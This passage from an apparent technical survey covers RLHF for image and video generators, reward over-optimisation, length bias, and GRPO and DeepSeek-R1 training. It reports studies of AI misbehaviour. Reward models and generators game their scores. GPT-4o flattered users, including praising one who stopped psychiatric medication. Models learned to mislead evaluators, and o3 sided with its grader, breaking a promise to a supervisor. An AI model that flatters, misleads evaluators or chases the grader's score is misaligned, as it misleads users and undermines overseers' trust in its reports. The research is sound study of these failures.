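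The network predicts an average μ for the next, cleaner picture, and software draws the picture from a bell curve around μ with a fixed spread σ:

p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = Normal( μ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² )

Here c is the prompt. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of one path from noise to picture. But countless paths can end in the same picture, so its own probability is an integral over all of them, as Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) set out in *DPOK*:

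p(x_0 | c) = ∫ p(x_T) · p(x_{T−1} | x_T, c) · … · p(x_0 | x_1, c) dx_1 … dx_T

A language model has no such problem, because it writes a given sequence of tokens in only one order.

### Learning what people want in a picture

A reward model only has to score finished pictures, so this part of RLHF carried over easily to image generation. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) began with the problem of matching pictures to their prompts. They used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make 27,528 pictures from prompts that specified a number, a colour or a background. Labellers marked each picture good or bad. They marked 70% of the pictures for colour prompts as good, but only 34% of those for counting prompts.

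The reward model learned to predict these labels. For each good picture, it also had to pick out the real prompt from altered ones, such as "blue dog" in place of "red dog". On prompts about objects missing from its training data, its predictions matched people's choices between two pictures about 80% of the time.

It is easier to say whether a picture shows three dogs than which of two pictures is better. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts from real users and hired labellers through an annotation company. The labellers rated four to nine pictures per prompt for accuracy, quality and harmlessness, then ranked them.

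In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people generated pictures for their own purposes. The app showed two pictures, the user chose one or called a tie, and a new picture replaced the rejected one. The reward model trained on these choices is called PickScore.

| Reward model | Training and test data | Agreement with human choices | Agreement between people |
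|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts | 65.1% | 65.3% between labellers, 71.2% between researchers |
| PickScore | About 584,000 pairs from 37,523 prompts | 70.5% | 68.0% between outside judges and users |

The two rows use different tests. PickScore's test gives half a point when only the model or only the user calls a tie, so random guessing scores 56.8%. ImageReward scored 61.1% on that test. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but the human judges were their friends and colleagues, who did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

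PickScore sometimes gives a prettier picture a higher score than one that matches the prompt better. Image generators can pick up this kind of bias in training. *Divide, Evaluate, and Refine* (2023) examined a version of Stable Diffusion trained on other human preference data, and found that its pictures looked better but did not match complex prompts significantly better.

A later version of Pick-a-Pic has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026). Each user in the data has an anonymous code, which *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses to fit a separate reward for each of 631 people instead of a single reward for everyone.

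### First attempts at training

Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on its own pictures, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. Nine people then compared the trained model's pictures with the original model's for 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the trained model's pictures matched the prompt better. Picking the best four of 16 pictures from the original model did almost as well, at 46%, and did not reduce image quality, but it takes more computing for every request.

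Xu and colleagues used the reward model to adjust the generator directly. A reward model is a network, so software can calculate how a small change in a picture would change the picture's score, and trace that back to the generator's parameters. They did this at a random late step, because ImageReward could tell good pictures from bad ones after about 30 of the 40 steps. On real users' prompts, people preferred the trained model's pictures to the original's 59% of the time. In the same test, they preferred pictures from Xu and colleagues' version of Lee and colleagues' weighting method only 40% of the time, perhaps because real prompts are more varied than the earlier ones, such as requests for coloured dogs.

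### Each denoising step as an action

Reinforcement learning can avoid the integral by treating every denoising step as an action. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, call their version denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). The gradient of the expected reward is

E( r(x_0, c) × Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) )

The average is over paths that the model has just generated, so software needs only the probabilities of the steps on those paths. Each step is a draw from a bell curve, which gives

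log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

Suppose the network predicted 0.50 for the brightness of one pixel and the random draw gave 0.58. Training moves the prediction towards 0.58 if the finished picture scores above average for its prompt, and away from 0.58 if it scores below average. DDPO also uses PPO's clipping.

The method works with any score, including the size of the image file. Black and colleagues scored images with a predictor of visual appeal trained on 176,000 human ratings. They also had a vision-language model describe each image, and software compared the description with the prompt. The original model never produced an image of "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given it nothing to reinforce. It improved on that prompt because training on easier prompts carried over.

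Fan and colleagues used ImageReward as the reward and added a KL penalty. The divergence between two models' finished pictures involves the same integral, so they penalised an upper bound on it:

D_KL( p(x_0) ‖ p_ref(x_0) ) ≤ Σ_t E( D_KL( p(x_{t−1} | x_t) ‖ p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) ) )

With equal spreads, each term on the right is just ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²). Keeping the steps similar therefore keeps the pictures similar.

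Eight people compared this method with reward-weighted training and preferred it for both accuracy and image quality. The test covered only four prompts, with a separate model trained for each. Given the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to produce pictures related to the whiskey of that name. After training based on human preferences, it produced flowers.

### Denoising error in place of probability

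DPO needs the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for each picture. Diffusion-DPO, by Bram Wallace and colleagues, gets around this in three moves, which *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) sets out:

1. It applies DPO to whole denoising paths, whose log-ratios are sums over steps.
2. It moves the average over paths and steps outside the loss, so that training can use one random step at a time.
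3. It replaces each step's log-probability with the error in predicting the noise.

The second step uses Jensen's inequality. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average margin. For margins of 2 and −1, the average loss is 0.72, while the loss at their average, 0.5, is 0.47. Training therefore lowers the average loss, which is an upper bound on the loss that cannot be computed.

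For the third move, software adds known noise ε to each stored picture and measures the error e = ‖ε − predicted ε‖². With w for the preferred picture and l for the other, the loss is

−log σ( −(β/2) × [ (e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref) ] )

Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.30 on both pictures, and the policy has an error of 0.28 on the preferred one and 0.33 on the rejected one. The bracket is then −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05. If β is 40, the policy gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(1), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. The policy can also lower this loss by getting worse at both pictures, as long as its error rises more on the rejected one, much as DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely.

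The noisy pictures here come from adding noise to finished ones. A variant called D3PO instead uses the noisy pictures that the model itself produces while denoising, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024).

### Putting randomness back

Many newer generators use flow matching. Training mixes a picture with noise, x_t = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise, and the network learns to predict the velocity v, which is the noise minus the picture. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the velocity back to t = 0. Every step after the initial noise is deterministic, so reinforcement learning has no alternative steps to try and no convenient step probabilities to adjust.

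Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add noise to each step and a correction that compensates for it. For a step of size h, the rule is

x_{t−h} = x_t − h × [ v + (σ_t² / 2t) × (x_t + (1 − t)v) ] + σ_t √h × ε

In the limit of small steps, the pictures at every noise level have the same distribution as before, but each step is again a random draw from a bell curve. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that another method, DanceGRPO, makes the same change.

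The rest of the method is GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same prompt. For a counting prompt, the reward is 1 minus the relative error. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the images show 4, 3, 3 and 2, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

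| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, colours and positions (GenEval) | 63% | 95% |
| Counting only | 50% | 95% |
| Counting five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |
| Writing the requested text | 59% | 92% |
| PickScore | 21.7 | 23.3 |

GPT-4o scored 84% on GenEval. The largest gains came from automatic checks, and only the last row used a reward learned from human preferences. Generating training pictures in 10 steps instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

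Later methods aim to reduce computation further. *OP-GRPO* (2026) trains on images from earlier versions of the policy and corrects for the difference between those versions and the current one. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that estimates PPO's probability ratio from the flow-matching loss, a substitution much like Diffusion-DPO's.

### Saturated colours and a single style

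Over-optimisation is often easy to see in pictures. Lee and colleagues' model sometimes produced oversaturated colours, duplicated objects or less varied pictures. They suspected that labellers had approved similarly saturated pictures because the instructions were mainly about matching the prompt. When they trained only on labelled pictures, a standard measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better) rose from 14.0 to 26.6. Adding unlabelled generated pictures and some of the original training data brought it down to 16.8 and also raised the reward.

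As Black and colleagues trained their image generator, its pictures of animals doing human activities became more like cartoons, although the reward did not specify a style. Perhaps cartoons of such scenes are more common than photographs, or the vision-language model recognised them more easily. When the reward was for a given number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. For example, one picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

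Repeated training can also make a model worse than it was at the start. Xu and colleagues tested RAFT, which trains a generator on its own highest-scoring pictures. People preferred its pictures to the original model's 50% of the time after one round, 31% after two and 21% after three.

Black and colleagues dealt with the problem by looking through saved versions of each model and choosing the last one before its pictures deteriorated. They cited earlier evidence that a KL penalty might do no more than stopping early. The *Flow-GRPO* experiments point the other way. The table gives a separate measure of image quality, which was 4.07 before training:

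| Reward | Task score, no KL penalty | Task score, with penalty | Quality, no penalty | Quality, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Accurate text | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

With the penalty, the models reached nearly the same task scores and kept their image quality, though training took longer. The quality scores in the last row look fine even without the penalty, but that model had converged on one style and produced almost identical pictures from different starting noise. Measures that score each picture separately cannot detect this. The penalty preserved variety, although Liu and colleagues still saw models occasionally exploit the reward on some prompts.

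### Human feedback for video

Many of the same researchers had already applied preference training to video. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they collected 182,000 comparisons of videos from 12 models. Labellers judged visual quality, motion and match with the prompt separately, and could declare ties. They also scored each video from 1 to 5. Reward models trained on the comparisons were more accurate than those trained on the scores at every dataset size tested.

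The reward model, VideoReward, matched people's preferences on 73.6% of pairs of videos from modern generators, excluding ties. An earlier model, VideoScore, scored 71.7% on older, two-second videos but only 50.2% on modern ones, which is no better than guessing. A reward model can become useless as generators improve, for much the same reason that labels from early in training stop being enough.

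The team then adapted Diffusion-DPO to flow matching. The derivation gives a penalty strength of β(1 − t)², which almost vanishes at the noisiest steps. They also tried keeping β constant. The table shows how often VideoReward preferred the trained model's videos to the original's:

| Training | Visual quality | Motion | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred videos | 61% | 76% | 46% |
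| DPO, β(1 − t)² | 88% | 91% | 28% |
| DPO, constant β | 91% | 81% | 68% |

The version that follows the mathematics more closely learned to make smooth, attractive videos, but they matched their prompts less well and had visual artefacts. VideoReward had also labelled the training pairs, so its percentages for the trained models are probably too high. Human judges did, however, favour the constant-β model over the original. Too much training still damaged the videos, and the team limited the damage by training only a small set of added parameters.

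They also used the reward model's gradient to steer each denoising step, so the balance could be changed without retraining. When all the weight was on matching the prompt, the steered videos won 70% of comparisons on that measure and 46% on motion. When the weight was split between visual quality and motion, they won 27% on matching the prompt and 93% on motion.

By November 2026 a video generator could act as its own reward model. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) trains a generator on preferences, then scores a video by comparing the trained model's velocity predictions with the reference model's, much like DPO's implicit reward. The 14-billion-parameter model was 89% accurate on held-out preference pairs, about 6 percentage points better than a reward model built on the generator's internal features. The method can score a video at any noise level, but it adds fresh noise to the finished video, so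 the score does not reflect the particular denoising path that produced the video.

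## When human approval and human intent come apart

RLHF can fail in three ways to teach a model what people want. The reward model can mispredict which answer labellers would prefer. Labellers can prefer an answer that is false or bad for the user. And the policy can learn to pursue the score itself, so that it behaves well only when it expects this to earn a high score.

### How true reward rises and then falls

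Stiennon and colleagues had seen summaries get worse while their predicted reward kept rising, but tracing that curve with human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model and whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

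They optimised in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how quickly true reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

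| Method | Slope | d at the peak | True reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α − 2βd | α / (2β) | α² / (4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | α − β − β log d | e^(α/β − 1) | β e^(α/β − 1) |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n (both invented). The peak is at d = 2.5, where the true reward is 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers per prompt:

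| Answers per prompt | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |

With these numbers, best-of-n takes too much compute to be practical long before it does much damage. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the policy keeps changing with every update. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the policy's true reward peaks at about 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20, and falls to zero at a divergence of about 148.

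Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

Some of the gap between predicted and true reward is ordinary noise. If a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected true reward only 1 point above average. This noise slows improvement in the true reward but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops working.

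Larger proxies had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the true reward available at a given KL divergence. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings. It may well, since the penalty clearly protected image quality in the Flow-GRPO experiments.

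They found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. The reasoning starts from the fact that the best of N random draws from a bell curve beats the average by roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons can give information about at most 2M answers, so extra data helps, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises √log M by only about 40%.

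The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the results for the smallest proxy, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. This study also used a reward model, with 70 billion parameters, in place of human labellers, so neither study measures the harm done when people themselves choose badly.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models overvalue. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. They grouped answers by length and measured how much of the gain in reward remained within the groups. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a target length.

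| Comparisons | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions (Stack) | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations (RLCD) | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Language models judged the answers in the last two columns and may favor long ones, but that can't fully explain the results. When the team picked the longest of eight SFT answers to each WebGPT question, those answers won only 48% of the time, although they were longer than those from the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target. Whatever the reason, a win over SFT is poor evidence that a reward model has learned much about quality.

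A reward model's bias toward longer answers is harder to remove than to find. When the team balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. The model had relied heavily on length to predict labellers' choices.

Some newer reward models have the opposite fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) had five reward models compare wrong answers to school maths problems with correct ones, either concise or padded to more than twice the length. An older model favoured padding. Several recent ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalised padding so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The reward models also penalised uncertainty, and their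 accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed it.

Fein and colleagues reduced both faults by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponds to length or hedging and subtracting it. The same method did not work well for sycophancy, which seems to be more entangled with the model's other representations. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing any one shortcut can push optimisation towards another, because reward models rely on several correlated shortcuts at once.

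### Using several reward models

If each reward model has different flaws, a policy should find it harder to fool several at once. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean with a deduction for disagreement. The choice matters, as an invented example shows:

| Answer | Scores from three reward models | Mean | Lowest |
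|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a flaw in one model | 1, 1, 5.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Good | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

The exploit has the higher mean score, but the good answer ranks first if answers are compared by their lowest score. No way of combining the scores helps if every reward model makes the same mistake.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the reward models in an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained five language models from different random starting points and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they gave different scores to answers from a policy optimised against one of them. Ensembles built from different pretrained models were harder to exploit than ensembles built from the same one, and both were harder to exploit than a single reward model.

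Some exploits still got past ensembles of reward models, which had all learned from the same preference data. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused stock formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an unbiased ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n for n members. If the ensemble's members share a bias, it converges on the policy that the bias favours. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where several language models judged solutions to maths problems, their combined reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall.

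### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

A reward model that predicted labellers perfectly would still inherit their weaknesses, including a liking for agreement. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The assistants rated a text more favourably when the user claimed to have written it, abandoned correct answers when asked "are you sure?", leaned towards answers the user had hinted at, and repeated the user's mistakes.

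The researchers then looked for the cause in Anthropic's preference data. Labellers were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a truthful one. Training on those choices rewards a policy for flattery. Sycophancy may have other causes too, since pretraining text contains many examples of people agreeing with one another.

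The problem reached hundreds of millions of people in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The rollout finished on 25 April, and within days users were posting examples of the model praising them extravagantly and supporting dangerous decisions. In one example, it congratulated someone who reported stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

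OpenAI explained the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company released several other changes at the same time, each of which had looked beneficial alone, so we cannot tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

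Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its scores on standard tests were good, the users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test scores and trial results and launched the model. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor check on a reward based on users liking it, because flattery raises both. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, offer some users early trials, and treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good.

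Measurements from 2026 suggest that sycophancy persists, although they are hard to combine into one figure. Fein and colleagues found a sycophantic bias in the five reward models they tested, including one that led a public ranking. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that features that adapt an assistant to its user can make flattery worse. Ye and colleagues, who reviewed seventy papers and surveyed 106 experts, found broad agreement that sycophancy is serious but not on which behaviours count as sycophantic, so a falling score on one test may be a poor guide to results on another.

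### Wrong answers that look right

Flattery is easy to recognise once someone points it out, but people can miss other errors even when they are looking for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied such errors in two models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. The team trained both with PPO, without any instruction to deceive.

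For the questions, the reward came from a model of human judgements, either on that task or on general chatbot answers. For the programs, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had tried a couple of simple tests, so the team imitated them by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

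| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the errors were.

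After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which led the students to rely on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed those tests. One such program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its failure was easy to spot.

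Evaluators spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models', or slightly longer, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the team trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The weak reward was therefore the likely cause. The experiment is less informative about how often this happens in practice, because the models were small, the tasks were difficult and the time limits were tight. A technique that could detect deliberately planted sabotage from a model's internal activations did little better than chance here.

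### Seeking the score itself

A policy could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and produce that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, such a policy behaves exactly like one that shares the developer's aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and gives an example from late in the training of OpenAI's o3. When a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

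To tell the two kinds of policy apart, the researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos, according to which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy got documents with the roles swapped. The measure is

gap = rate of behaviour f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite

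The documents have to give the two parties conflicting wishes. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models tended to respond as if everyone else wanted the same.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for four stages of one o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On harmless matters of coding style, averaged over 14 tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The team also ran a test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can finish its task only by breaking the promise:

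| Stage of training | Promises broken, grader rewards finishing | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. It behaved roughly the same when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but became mostly honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though this went against the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership. A developer who saw only the honest version might conclude that the model valued honesty.

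A further check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, up from 33 before that training, and 15 points for the other, up from 2.

The tasks were short, and the main trend comes from a single run. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. The run was not ordinary RLHF, so it cannot show how much reward-seeking comes from training on human preferences. Still, the same incentive exists whenever a model can learn what its grader rewards.

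### Are the limits fundamental?

Casper and colleagues argued in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that better practice could solve some of RLHF's problems but not all. They listed several fundamental problems, including that people cannot judge difficult tasks well and can be misled, that a reward model can generalise wrongly even from correct labels, and that optimising any imperfect reward invites exploitation of its flaws. They proposed that developers combine RLHF with other safeguards rather than abandon it.

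Better feedback might keep these problems tolerably small. The evidence mostly supports this for exploitation of the reward model. Fresh labels stopped the Atari agents' exploits from lasting, and Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Covering the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, should add βd log k to the true reward. In the earlier example with β = 0.4, four rounds would raise the reward at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to about 4.3. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances simply add up.

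Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested fresh feedback on writing short stories and planning AI safety experiments, tasks with no answer key. A stronger model stood in for the human expert and wrote detailed critiques, and a weaker reward model learned from them. Without any expert feedback, training with the weaker reward model achieved 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on plans before over-optimisation set in. With regular critiques of the policy's latest work, it achieved the full improvement on both tasks, using a third as many expert judgements as direct training on stories and a tenth as many on plans. Reward models that learned only from the expert's scores failed sooner.

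But that experiment defines the expert's opinion as the truth, so it can't show what happens when the expert is wrong. The proposed remedy when experts are wrong is to help the people who judge. A model can break a task into parts, as in OpenAI's work on summarising books. It can also write tests, point out flaws, or debate another model in front of the judge. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

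Their own results do not show that people are incapable of judging these tasks, since groups of people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions. Quick judgement failed under pressure from training, and that is partly a matter of money. Casper and colleagues' objection is stronger for work that no group of people could check at any price, where the case for assisted evaluation rests more on hope than on experiments.

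Reward-seeking is harder to fix with better labels. A policy that correctly predicts its grader gets full reward on every new example, so adding examples leaves training with nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing models for reward-seeking throughout training, but acknowledge that their own test may stop working once models can recognise that someone has altered their beliefs.

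## Human preferences beside checkable rewards, from 2024

Some tasks do not need a learned reward model because software can check the output, either by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known result or by running a program against a set of tests. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) called training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The policy receives a reward only if its output passes the check.

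Checks are attractive mainly because they are harder to exploit than reward models. Making an answer longer or more confident doesn't change whether its number matches the correct one. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used no reward model for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, because they had seen policies exploit reward models during long training runs and because retraining one takes a lot of computing power.

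Checks can miss errors too. A correct final number can follow from bad reasoning, and a set of tests covers only the cases someone thought of. Wen and colleagues' programming model, for example, earned its reward by passing two easy tests. To build better tests, Guo and colleagues had a model write programs that generate difficult inputs. They then threw out any test that known correct solutions failed, and kept tests that exposed known wrong ones. They left mathematical proofs out of the training data because proofs were too hard to check.

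A policy can also get better at passing a check while getting worse at things the check doesn't measure. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on instructions that software can verify, such as a word limit. Its score on those instructions rose, but the quality of its ordinary chat answers fell.

### GRPO step by step

The usual algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, it works like this:

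1. The policy writes a group of answers. DeepSeek-R1 used 16.
2. The check gives each answer a reward.
3. Software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Every token in an answer receives that advantage, and training updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

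A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

| Rewards | Advantages | Advantages without dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
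| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 for all | 0 for all |

A group of answers with identical rewards provides no training signal, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. They also don't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it.

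Dropping PPO's value function helps most with models that reason at length. The value function has to predict the reward from a half-finished answer, which is especially hard when the model may later retract what it wrote at the start. Even so, GRPO may perform only slightly better than PPO. On a set of maths problems, Guo and colleagues found that PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning.

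The two algorithms also handle the KL penalty differently. PPO deducts it from the reward at every token, so long answers accumulate larger deductions, which may discourage long reasoning. GRPO adds an estimate of the divergence to the loss instead:

u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref / π

The estimate is 0 when the two models give an answer the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference model is half as likely as the policy to write an answer, u is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. Because u averages 1 over the policy's own answers, the average of the whole expression is the average of −log u, which is the KL divergence.

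DeepSeek barely restrained its policy. It set the KL penalty's coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. In one stage it set the clipping limit to 10, compared with InstructGPT's 0.2, because a low limit stopped the model from learning from many of its tokens. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty altogether and saw no resulting over-optimisation or instability.

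### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, first used GRPO on a pretrained model with no SFT. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and followed the required layout. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

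To get a model people could use, the team went back to the pretrained model and trained it in four stages:

1. **SFT on a few thousand worked solutions.** R1-Zero wrote the solutions, and software kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a model imitated that style for the rest, and people checked the results.
2. **Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.** An added reward measured the share of words in the right language.
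3. **SFT on about 800,000 examples.** Some 600,000 were reasoning examples generated with the stage 2 model, which the team kept only if the answer was correct. The rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Automatic checks supplied the reward for reasoning, and reward models supplied it for general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | Chat answers (AlpacaEval 2) |
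|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
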